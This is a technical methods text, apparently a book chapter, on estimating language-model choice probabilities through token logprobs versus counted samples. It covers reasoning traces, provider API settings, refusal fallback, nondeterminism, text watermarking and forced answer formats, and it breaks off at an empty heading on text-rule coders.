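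Reading token probabilities removes the randomness of token sampling but not the randomness in which note the inspector wrote. With 100 notes on defective batches and one draw from each, the estimate of context A's probability of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.040. Reading the probability after each of those notes lowers the standard error to 0.026. The experimenter would need about 237 notes with one draw each to get the same standard error by counting.

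### From logprobs to action probabilities

The answer may not be the first token of the reply. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate journal articles from one to four stars. The paper reports the logprobs for one reply, "Score: 3*". At the first position, "Score" had a probability of 77% and the digit 3 had 0.06%. The rating came at the fourth position, where 3, 2 and 4 had logprobs of −0.0032, −5.75 and −9.88, or probabilities of 0.9968, 0.0032 and 0.00005. More than half of all samples of 200 draws would contain no two-star rating, so reading token probabilities is especially useful for rare actions.

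Each option needs a label that is a single token and can't be confused with the start of another option. REJECT fails this test if a model's vocabulary splits it into RE and JECT, because RE could also be the start of REFUSE. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) labelled its two options 1 and 2. If an option has several spellings, the experimenter should add their probabilities. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) did this for a question about the 2016 US election, where "Don", "donald" and "Tru" all stood for Donald Trump.

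If an answer takes several tokens, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{REJECT}) = P(\text{RE}) \times P(\text{JECT} \mid \text{RE})$$

In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had to handle answers that span several tokens. The answers were whole numbers from 0 to 30, and some models write 23 as a 2 followed by a 3. They counted a 2 as the answer "2" only if the next token ended the reply. Otherwise the probability of "2" would have included that of every number in the twenties. Logprobs cover only the text that the model generated, so a reply of 23 shows which digits could have followed the 2, but not which could have followed a 1. Finding that out takes another request that forces the reply to begin with 1.

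A refusal has no label of its own. The token "I" might begin either "I can't help with that" or "I would reject this batch". Reading token probabilities therefore gives a probability for each option offered and one combined probability for everything else.

### How much probability falls on valid answers

*Coverage* is the total probability of the valid answers among the returned tokens. Montero-Porras and colleagues received five tokens per position. They excluded every cell (one model under one condition) with coverage below 0.90 and did not fill in missing probabilities. A model that spreads its choices evenly over 31 numbers can't reach 0.90 with five tokens, so the remaining cells overrepresent concentrated choices.

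Wasson and colleagues used only two options, and average coverage was 0.9999 for GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, 0.989 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.984 for Llama 4. They then normalised by dividing each option's probability by the total for the two.

Even a small amount of missing probability can affect a Blackwell comparison. Suppose a readout gives the photograph's table as (0.60, 0.05), with 2% of the probability missing in each state. The true probabilities of REJECT could be as high as 0.62 and 0.07, so their ratio, which is 12 in the readout, could be anywhere from 8.6 to 12.4. The experimenter should check that the ranking holds at both ends of that range.

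Normalising is riskier when coverage is low. In a new context, H, the model refuses 60% of the time in both states. It answers REJECT 30% of the time and ACCEPT 10% on defective batches, and REJECT 10% and ACCEPT 30% on sound ones. Normalising gives (0.75, 0.25), which ranks above the sensor log's (0.70, 0.30). But if half the batches are defective and either error has a loss of 1, a manager would lose an average of 0.40 per batch with H and 0.30 with the log, because she has to guess after every refusal. Neither full table ranks above the other, so the ranking is produced by normalising. The remainder should therefore have its own column unless it is negligible in both states.

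Some software instead blocks every token except the valid options before the model answers. This also normalises the probabilities of the valid options, but it doesn't record how much probability the blocked tokens had.

### Experiments that read choices this way

Montero-Porras and colleagues tested seven models, with reasoning turned off, on two games about shared resources. In one, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 units from a common pool. They measured how much pre-filling a number in the prompt raised the probability of that number, compared with a prompt without one. The average increase was 0.53 when they told the player it could change the number, 0.70 when they told it that the system suggested the number, and 0.42 when they told it to "select whatever number you prefer". When the pre-filled number was 18, Llama 3.3 70B chose it with probability 0.99 under the first wording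 and 0.00 under the last.

Ten draws would have been enough to detect a change that large. Reading token probabilities was more useful for showing how the remaining probability was spread over the other 30 numbers. But Montero-Porras and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their token probabilities weren't available.

Wasson and colleagues used token probabilities to test whether models' moral choices fit any ranking. They paired short descriptions of violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and asked five models which violation in each pair was worse. The 126 pairs covered six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in total. A ranking fits a set if, in every pair, the model picks the violation ranked worse with a probability of at least 0.5. The choices in 36 of the 60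 sets fit some ranking, but only 8 sets did when the threshold was raised to 0.9.

Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking, or how it failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking. These four rankings were nearly alike, though none matched the ranking from any individual set. Pooling can therefore create a new ranking, as it did here, and it can also remove a Blackwell ranking found in the separate tables.

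Some services return different token probabilities when the same prompt is repeated, although Wasson and colleagues argue that these probabilities contain no sampling noise and are identical every time. Thelwall and Yang show five replies to the same request, four of them with identical text. The probability of three stars was 82% in two of those four and 92% in the other two. A shift of ten percentage points could move a close choice across 50%, so it is worth repeating some requests and averaging the probabilities.

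### Does the readout match the written answer?

Early instruction-tuned models often failed this test. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six Llama 2 and Mistral models 414 survey questions, with the options in ten different orders. They recorded the option letter with the highest probability at the first token, however small that probability was, and used a trained classifier to identify the choice in the written reply. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter one. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, because the first-token method always yields an option, even when the model goes on to decline.

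The mismatch also affected exam questions. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens, while Mixtral, a stronger model, scored 66.3% and 65.9%. Worked examples could make the problem worse. When a dummy example in the prompt ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers generally scored higher than first tokens on exam questions.

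*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a first token can mislead. A reply may start with a token that isn't an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", which a coverage check detects. A reply may also start with a valid option letter that isn't meant as an answer. The "A" in "A possible answer could be C" is an article here, but it matches an option, so a coverage check doesn't detect the problem.

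Their remedy is prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and reading the next token. This raised average accuracy for each of the eight models they tested, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, going from 33.9% to 72.1% on one exam benchmark. But an instruction in the prompt alone brought it to 70.2%, so most of that improvement didn't require prefilling. On a benchmark of moral decisions, prefilling lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%.

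Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the readout describes what the model does in normal use. If the deployed software doesn't prefill, the readout comes from a different setup. Prefilling changes the text before the answer, which can change the choice, and makes it harder for the model to refuse.

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open-weight models, using 32 million simulated responses. They changed the order and labels of the options and measured how often the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest models, first-token readouts scored 0.27, while answers in a fixed format that allowed only valid options scored 0.74. The instructions also differed, so part of the gap may come from the answer format rather than the readout. Their main measure was how well the answers matched those of real people,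 which doesn't show whether a readout matches how often the model itself gives each answer. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, supports token probabilities, restricted answers and open answers, so an experimenter can compare them.

Thelwall and Yang come closer to testing whether token probabilities match sampled frequencies. They scored 96,800 articles five times each, grouped the articles that had the same token probabilities, and counted the scores these articles received in other runs. The frequencies were close to the token probabilities, though not identical. Asking the model to state the percentages worked much worse. More than half of its replies gave the same percentages (10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for one, two, three and four stars), but the articles with those replies received three stars more than 90% of the time.

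### Probabilities in the middle of a text

A readout is always conditional on the text before it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, show how misleading this can be. They asked eight models to write a long list of numbers that followed a stated distribution, and recorded the token probabilities at every step. In one task, the digit 4 should have made up 20% of the list and each other digit from 1 to 9 should have made up 10%. The table gives the average gap per digit from those targets:

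| Model | Probabilities at each step | Probabilities averaged over steps | Frequencies in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.182 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.151 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4o | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.036 |

A model that was certain of one digit at every step would have a gap of about 0.2 in the first column. DeepSeek and Qwen came close to that gap, yet their finished lists were near the target. Gu and colleagues call such models deterministic and models like Mistral-Small exploratory. Someone who read the token probabilities at a single step of DeepSeek's list would have seen near-certainty about one digit and learned almost nothing about that digit's share of the list.

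Averaged over all steps, the probabilities matched the list frequencies to within 0.04 per digit for every model. They should roughly agree, because the software drew each number from the probabilities at its step. But each number in a list depends on those before it, so the numbers are not independent draws. For the same reason, asking a model for 100 verdicts on a note in one reply can't replace making 100 separate requests.

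### After a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace affects the verdict in the same way. In the earlier example of the vague note, the model opens with one of two remarks, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and then rejects the batch 55% or 5% of the time. The choice probability is

$$P(\text{REJECT} \mid x) = 0.60 \times 0.55 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.35$$

Reading the verdict's probability after one trace gives either 0.55 or 0.05, never 0.35. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) write the answer probability as a sum over possible traces and point out that a single reply shows only one of them.

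Turning reasoning off doesn't solve the problem. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an answer's probability summed over reasoning traces from its probability when the model answers without reasoning. The two can differ greatly, as they did for Qwen in Foster's game. The moral-values study and the study of pre-filled numbers both turned reasoning off, so their results apply only to immediate answers.

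What does work is to sample $N$ traces $r_1, \dots, r_N$, read the probability after each and take the average. Compare this with counting the verdicts $a_i$ that follow the same traces:

$$\hat P_{\text{read}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P(a \mid x, r_i), \qquad \hat P_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if draw $i$ ended in action $a$ and 0 otherwise. Both estimates are unbiased, because the model produces each trace with its own probability $P(r \mid x)$, so on average both equal the sum over traces. To compare their noise, write $P$ for $P(a \mid x)$ and $P_r$ for $P(a \mid x, r)$. The variance of one counted verdict splits into two parts:

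$$P(1-P) = \operatorname{Var}_r(P_r) + E_r\big[P_r(1-P_r)\big]$$

Reading token probabilities removes the variance that comes from drawing a verdict after each trace, but keeps the variance that comes from differences between traces. The removed part can't be negative, so reading is never noisier than counting. *The Weakest Link* (2026) proves the same kind of result for training language models, where exact averages replace sampled tokens. Statisticians call the technique Rao–Blackwellisation, after C. R. Rao and the same David Blackwell.

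In the example, the variance of 0.2275 is the sum of 0.0600 between traces and 0.1675 within them. With 100 traces, counting answers has a standard error of 0.048 and reading probabilities has one of 0.024, so reading is as precise as counting almost four times as many answers. The advantage shrinks when the reasoning nearly determines the answer. If every trace left the probability of REJECT at either 0.99 or 0.01, with the same overall probability of 0.35, the standard errors would be 0.048 for counting and 0.047 for reading.

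To estimate how often the model would choose each action, we have to average probabilities over all the traces. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) instead averages raw token scores across traces to write one shared answer, and one variant uses only the shortest traces. In the example, averaging scores would give 0.26 instead of 0.35. Arzhantsev and colleagues amplify the answers with the most support, and with their amplification strength set to 2, the exact formula would turn 0.35 into 0.22. Both methods are designed to produce better answers, so their outputs don't estimate the model's choice frequencies. Using only short traces would also bias a choice table if the model reasons for longer before one verdict than before the other. Traces that reach the length limit without a verdict count as UNCLEAR.

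### When to read and when to count

Reading token probabilities is better than counting sampled answers when the deployed system answers immediately with a single token, the coverage is close to 1 in both states, and the service returns the probabilities. The experimenter can also convert probabilities read at temperature 1 to choice probabilities at another temperature $T$ by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and normalising, separately for each text. This requires the returned tokens to include every token with an appreciable probability at the new temperature.

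Counting sampled answers is right when the model's reasoning is hidden, when it writes free text, or when it often refuses, because no single position in the reply then contains the choice. If the service returns token probabilities after the reasoning trace, averaging them across traces is worthwhile when the traces leave the answer undecided. When the traces already settle the answer, averaging adds work for little gain. Turning reasoning off just to read the probabilities is a mistake if the factory's software will leave it on.

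With immediate answers, the experimenter can use both methods without extra requests, since each request returns a sampled verdict and its probabilities. Comparing the two results also helps catch mistakes. For the inspector's notes on defective batches, the share of REJECTs in 200 requests at $T = 1$ should fall within about four percentage points of the average readout 95% of the time. A larger gap suggests that the experimenter read the wrong position, missed a spelling or left truncation on.

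## What commercial services allow and what they disturb

The plan for the factory was to name one main temperature, repeat the experiment at a temperature near zero, and read token probabilities where possible. This requires control over how the model samples, which experimenters mostly no longer have with the newest commercial models. Companies run these models on their own servers, and outside programs reach them through an interface (an API) that accepts some settings and rejects others.

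### What each provider lets the experimenter set

Anthropic removed the sampling controls with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to the May entry on Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a value other than the default. According to the reference for Anthropic's Ruby library, models released after Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and they reject any top-k. Some older models, such as Opus 4.6, still accept other temperatures, but Anthropic regularly retires old models. Anthropic's *Create a Message* also lists no parameter for returning token probabilities or for setting a random seed to repeat a draw.

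Reasoning can't be turned off on some models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request to turn it off on that model now fails. The experimenter can only choose an effort level, from low to max. Sonnet 5.5 can still answer without reasoning first, at high effort or below. Several recent models, including Haiku 5.5, also reject prefilling, so an experimenter can't start the reply with "The correct option is:".

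OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists temperature, top-p and token probabilities as available only when the reasoning effort is "none", the model's default. At any other effort, requests that include these settings fail. On the older models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, such requests always fail, which is consistent with the fixed temperature that Izzard and colleagues encountered. Because support has changed within one family of models, it's worth sending a test request to any newer model before designing an experiment around these settings.

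Google's guide to Gemini 3 strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance on hard reasoning tasks. Outputs sampled at a temperature near zero could therefore reflect these problems as well as the model's top choices.

With an open-weight model on their own hardware, experimenters can set everything, and the weights stay the same until they replace them.

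| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 only | No control | Adjustable | Adjustable |
| Token probabilities | None | None | Yes | Yes, for every token |
| Answers without reasoning | No | No | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Control over weights and server | Provider | Provider | Provider | Experimenter |

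In the factory experiment, the experimenter can use Opus 5.5 to estimate a choice table at temperature 1 for a stated effort level, but only by counting sampled answers. The planned second run at a temperature near zero is impossible. Majority votes can't replace that run, because with reasoning, a majority vote and a low temperature can favour opposite answers. GPT-5.2 returns token probabilities only when there are no reasoning traces, so the experimenter can't average them over traces. Testing whether a ranking holds across temperatures therefore requires an open-weight model or an older commercial one, and the result supports a claim only about that model.

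### Software between the experimenter and the model

Other software may ignore a setting without returning an error, so the experimenter may not notice that it had no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 in this way. Someone who ran the factory experiment through it at temperatures of 0.2 and 1 would get two samples from the same setting, and could conclude that the ranking doesn't depend on temperature. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its own effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models.

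*Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (Agno, 2026) describes a bug with the same effect in Agno's programming library. The library treated an explicit temperature of 0 as if the user had set nothing, so Claude ran at its default, near 1. With contexts F and G from the section on temperature, an experimenter using that library would have reported that the complaint ranks above the weight at temperature zero, when the true ranking there is the reverse.

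Software can also change the prompt. In Won and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.8 refused to choose, but only when they called it directly. The safest course is to call the provider directly and save each request exactly as sent.

### Refusals and answers from another model

Refusals belong in the choice table as a separate action, but a program has to recognise them first. Anthropic lists three forms. The model may decline in ordinary words, the service may reject the input with an error, or a safety classifier (a separate program that screens requests and replies) may stop the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that in the last case the response looks successful, but a field gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. If the classifier acts before the model produces any output, the text is empty. A script that reads only the text cannot tell what an empty answer means, and one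 that skips empty answers would lose those refusals.

It is easy to trigger a refusal by accident, because the classifiers can decline prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply, for example in a field called "reasoning" before the verdict. A request for a short explanation is acceptable.

Anthropic also offers *fallback*, which sends a declined request to another Claude model and returns that model's answer. Experimenters have to turn it on, but they may inherit code in which it is already on. Suppose that notes on defective batches sometimes mention a hazardous solvent, and the classifier declines a quarter of them but none of the notes on sound batches. The original model would have rejected 80% of the declined batches, as it does the others, but the fallback model rejects only 10% of them. The note's probability of REJECT on defective batches falls to

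$$0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.625$$

and its table becomes (0.625, 0.20), which no longer ranks above the sensor log's (0.70, 0.30). With fallback off, the same draws would have given 0.60 for REJECT, 0.25 for REFUSE and 0.15 for ACCEPT on defective batches. That table does rank above the log's, since here a refusal is itself a sign of a defect.

Three details of the system matter for repeated draws:

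- After a fallback, the service remembers for about an hour which model answered, and it can send later requests with the same opening text straight to that model. Repeated draws from one note share all their text, so a single refusal could hand many later draws to the wrong model.
- If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the service returns the refusal instead. The share of refusals then depends on traffic.
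- If the classifier stops a streamed answer halfway, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so one verdict can come from two models.

The response always includes the name of the model that answered. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, notes that Inspect records this name for each generation. It also notes that fallback works only through Anthropic's own API, and that Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning on other cloud platforms and in batch mode. The same script can therefore produce different tables on different platforms. For a choice table, fallback should be off unless the deployed system uses it, in which case the table should be treated as a study of the whole system.

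### Reasoning effort and model versions

A request that doesn't set the effort level gets the model's default, which changes between versions. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so switching such a script from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 changes both the model and the effort level. Setting the level explicitly only partly solves this. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the two highest levels.

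More reasoning can change the verdicts. It can also cause missing answers, because reasoning counts towards the output limit. If the model reasons longest about vague notes, a tight limit turns those answers into UNCLEAR and leaves the easy ones. The experimenter should use the same reasoning effort in both contexts, set a generous output limit, and save the reasoning token count that the API returns.

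Model names can hide a change too. Anthropic's list includes both "claude-haiku-4-5" and "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001", and OpenAI offers a model called "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". The danger with an undated name is that the provider may point it at newer weights while the experiment is running. Suppose an experimenter runs all the inspector's notes, the model changes, and then the experimenter runs all the sensor logs:

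| | Note | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.70, 0.30) |
| New model | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.82, 0.18) |

The note ranks above the log for both models. But the experiment compares the old model's note with the new model's log, and in that comparison the log ranks higher.

Sending the requests in random order protects against a change of model during the experiment, because each context then gets about the same share of its answers from each model. The experimenter should still record the time of every request and compare the early answers with the late ones, since a ranking that holds for each model can disappear when their answers are pooled. Repeating a fixed set of about twenty prompts daily can reveal a change that the provider hasn't announced.

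### Different answers at temperature zero

Commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the answer should always be the same. Anthropic warns that results at 0.0 will not be fully deterministic. Some of the variation that users report comes from small differences in the prompt. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* advises checking for these first, because a single extra space can change the output.

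Horace He, writing for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He asked an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

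The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of its additions. Other people's traffic therefore shifts the token scores slightly, which changes the output when the top two scores are almost equal. Horace He got 1,000 identical texts by using calculations whose order doesn't depend on the size of the group. In a speed test on a smaller model, these calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26. Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a mode that uses this kind of calculation.

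For a choice table, the size of the problem depends on where the verdict comes in the output. A one-word verdict straight after the prompt will change only if the model is almost exactly undecided. A verdict after several hundred tokens of reasoning is less stable, because one early change can lead to a different argument. These changes are not draws from the model's distribution. The 992 to 8 split shows that two scores were close under that day's load, but it doesn't mean that the model gives Queens a probability of 0.992. An experimenter who runs one context at a busy time and the other at night could find a small difference caused by traffic, which is another reason to mix runs of the two contexts.

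### Anthropic's text watermark

A watermark in text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that someone with a secret key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced one for future Claude models, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to the release notes, Anthropic extended it to the older models Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 3 November. An experiment on Opus 4.7 in October and its replication in late November would therefore use the same model name but different sampling.

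A model normally uses a fresh random number to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". A watermark makes that choice depend on a key and a few preceding words instead. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but anyone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards.

Repeated draws from one prompt start from the same preceding words, so they may share the same random numbers, just as games that start at the same digit have the same rolls.

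How much this matters depends on the method. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). In the published version, the software turns the key and the last four tokens into a seed. It uses the seed to assign each token in the vocabulary a row of random bits, usually 30. It then draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament with one round per bit. In each match, the token with the higher bit for that round wins, and ties are broken at random.

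Let REJECT and ACCEPT be the only tokens with an appreciable probability, and let $x$ be the probability of REJECT before a round. Half of all seeds give the two tokens equal bits for that round, which leaves $x$ unchanged. A quarter favour REJECT, which then loses only if both players in the match are ACCEPT, so its probability rises to $1-(1-x)^2$. The remaining quarter favour ACCEPT, and the probability falls to $x^2$. The average over seeds is

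$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac14\left(2x - x^2\right) + \tfrac14 x^2 = x$$

So the watermark doesn't bias the choice on average. But for any one seed, the rounds push the probability towards 0 or 1. After a vague note, with $x = 0.35$, one round either keeps the probability at 0.35 or moves it to 0.58 or 0.12. After 30 rounds, nearly every seed gives a fixed answer, which is REJECT for about 35% of seeds and ACCEPT for the rest. Two draws with the same seed would then disagree only about 3% of the time, compared with about 46% for two ordinary draws from this note.

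It gets worse when the model answers at once with a single token. The last four tokens are then the end of the instructions and the markers that the provider adds, and these are the same for every note. All the notes share one seed. Each round either leaves a higher probability of REJECT above a lower one or keeps them equal, so the whole tournament acts almost like a cut-off. The model answers REJECT after every note for which its probability is above the cut-off and ACCEPT after the others. The cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it stays the same for the whole experiment. For the three sorts of inspector's note, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.15, the result would be one of these tables:

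| Where the cut-off falls | Chance | Choice table |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 15% | (1, 1) |
| Between 0.15 and 0.35 | 20% | (1, 0.25) |
| Between 0.35 and 0.95 | 60% | (0.75, 0) |
| Above 0.95 | 5% | (0, 0) |

The average of the four, weighted by their chances, is the correct (0.80, 0.20), but an experiment with one seed would never produce it, however many draws or notes it used. Rankings would also be unreliable. At temperature 1, the complaint in context F ranks above the weight in context G. With a single shared cut-off, the experiment would show this ranking only 40% of the time and the reverse 4% of the time, and otherwise both tables would be useless. The factory's use of SCRAP and SHIP in half its wordings gives some protection, because different tokens have different bits and so a different cut-off.

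All of this assumes the published method's usual settings, which Anthropic may have changed. It has not disclosed how many preceding tokens it uses, how many rounds there are or whether the key changes over time. In the published method, the software can also skip watermarking when it meets a group of preceding tokens it has already used. The basic form of this safeguard works only within a single response. Keeping a record across responses would extend it to repeated requests, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does this.

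Short answers may be exempt. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* reports that text of more than 200 tokens will carry the watermark. Anthropic gives no such threshold in its announcement and warns only that detection works badly on small samples. A service can't know how long a reply will be when it picks the first word, so 200 tokens may be the length needed to detect the watermark, not to apply it. Anthropic also writes that the watermark has no effect where only one word is right, as after "2 + 2 =". A REJECT with a probability of 0.35 isn't such a case, so the watermark could affect it even though the choice matters to the manager.

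It is also unclear whether the watermark covers hidden reasoning. If it does, the trace starts from the same seed every time, and repeated draws could be nearly identical. If it doesn't, each draw gets a fresh trace, and the shared seed matters only when the trace doesn't already determine the verdict. The API's count of reasoning tokens gives a hint, since the traces must differ if the count varies between draws.

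In internal tests, Anthropic found no effect of watermarking on content, creativity or readability, and it cites Google DeepMind's finding that users rated watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers alike. Those tests concern the quality of individual answers, so they could miss a watermark that made 100 sampled verdicts identical.

An experimenter can test whether the watermark's seed decides the verdict. The prompt includes a random code of ten or more characters and asks the model to copy it and then give its verdict immediately afterwards. The watermark can barely affect the copying, and each new code changes the words just before the verdict. The seed depends only on those words, so changing the batch number at the top of the prompt isn't enough. The test uses one vague note and 20 codes, with 20 draws per code. If the draws are independent and the probability of REJECT is 0.35, most codes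 will give between 3 and 11 REJECTs. If the seed decides the verdict, many codes will give 0 or 20, and every draw in the main experiment will need its own code, in both contexts. The codes can't vary the start of a hidden trace, so the reasoning-token counts still need checking.

A second test compares repeated answers to one prompt from Opus 4.6 at temperatures 1 and 0.99. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that on this model and several other older ones, text may not reliably carry the watermark at a non-default temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.99 changes a probability of 0.35 by only about 0.001, so if the answers vary much more at 0.99 than at 1, the watermark is the likely reason. This test is impossible on Opus 4.7 and later because the API accepts only the default temperature.

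### What a report must record

Many of these disturbances leave a trace in the API's response or in the request itself, so the experimenter should save both in full for every draw. A published choice table needs at least the following:

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact name in the request and the name in each response |
| Route | Provider, cloud platform, any intermediary, and the version of the client library |
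| Time | Date and time of each request, and the order of the contexts |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k and seed, or a statement that the service doesn't allow them |
| Reasoning | On or off, effort level, and reasoning tokens per draw |
| Length | The output limit and the number of answers that reached it |
| Prompt | The full text, including system instructions, tools and any required answer format |
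| Refusals | The reason each answer stopped, the refusal category, and errors |
| Fallback and retries | Whether fallback was on, which model answered, and the rule for repeating failed requests |
| Speed | Standard or fast mode, and batch or single requests |
| Watermark | Whether the provider lists the model as watermarked on that date, and the result of the test with random codes |
| Local runs | The exact weights, numerical precision, serving software and hardware |

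## Turning free-text answers into actions

A choice table has a column for each action, but a model returns text, so a *coder* has to assign each reply to a column. For example, it has to put the reply "I'd hold this batch until someone measures the cracks, though if that isn't possible I'd scrap it" under REJECT, ACCEPT, REFUSE or UNCLEAR. The coder can be a format that forces the model to pick an option, a fixed text rule, a person or a second model.

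The choice of coder can matter more than the choice of context. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same 1,319 answers to school maths questions with three text rules and got accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. That is a range of almost 36 points, whereas the inspector's note and the sensor log differ by only 10.

### Forced answer formats

The experimenter can ask the model to reply in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, with one field for the verdict. Many services can also enforce the format by blocking invalid tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that at each step the software works out which tokens could continue a valid answer.

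Enforcing the output format removes the need to code answers, but it can turn a refusal into a verdict. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits REJECT into RE and JECT, and REFUSE into RE and FUSE. Suppose also that, after some note, the model would write ACCEPT with probability 0.50, REFUSE with 0.30 and REJECT with 0.20. If the format allows only REJECT and ACCEPT, the first token is still RE half the time, and the only allowed continuation is JECT. The model therefore outputs REJECT half the time, although REJECT makes up only two in seven of the verdicts it would give without the constraint. The allowed values should therefore include REFUSE and UNCLEAR.

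Asking for a particular output format can change a model's choice. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 requests such as "Name a tree", with and without asking for JSON. Asking for JSON raised the share of "serendipity", the most common answer to "Pick a word", from 41% to 64%. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so the format mostly made the most common answers more common. But some models switched answers completely, such as Claude Fable 5, which never named cerulean as a colour in chat and always did in JSON. Enforcing the format had almost no effect beyond that of asking for it.

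Parikh's questions have no right answer, so they resemble the vague notes more than the notes about cracks. Other studies used questions with more to decide on:

- *DelegationBench* (2026) asked ten models the same 48 questions about when an AI agent should act without checking first. Across five formats, the share of "act" answers moved by 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.
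- Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three small models 60 descriptions of symptoms and four levels of urgency. Compared with a forced letter, free text raised accuracy by 16.7 points for Gemma 3 4B and lowered it by 10 points for Gemma 3 12B. It also lowered it by 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B, which could be chance.
- *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found next to no effect. It measured how far emotional narratives moved eight models' decisions to approve or deny something. The shift was −0.5% with JSON and −0.8% with free text, but each figure has a margin of about 3.5 points.

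Some frontier models also do worse when they must answer with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite their earlier test on an asthma emergency, in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right in at most 24% of forced-letter answers but in all free-text answers. Two Claude models had no such gap. In the three small models, the internal activations while reading a case carried the same information about its urgency under both formats. The format therefore seems to interfere at the step from the case to the answer, which is the step a choice table records.

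If the factory's software requires JSON, the manager needs the JSON table. Otherwise, a good compromise is to let the model reason in ordinary language and apply the format only to a final line. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tested this on a letter puzzle. After the same free reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.8% with an unconstrained plain-text answer and 91.6% with an enforced JSON answer. The prompt for the final line should name the actions rather than ask a yes-or-no question, because *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that yes-or-no wording made several older models more likely to answer "no".

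### Fixed text rules

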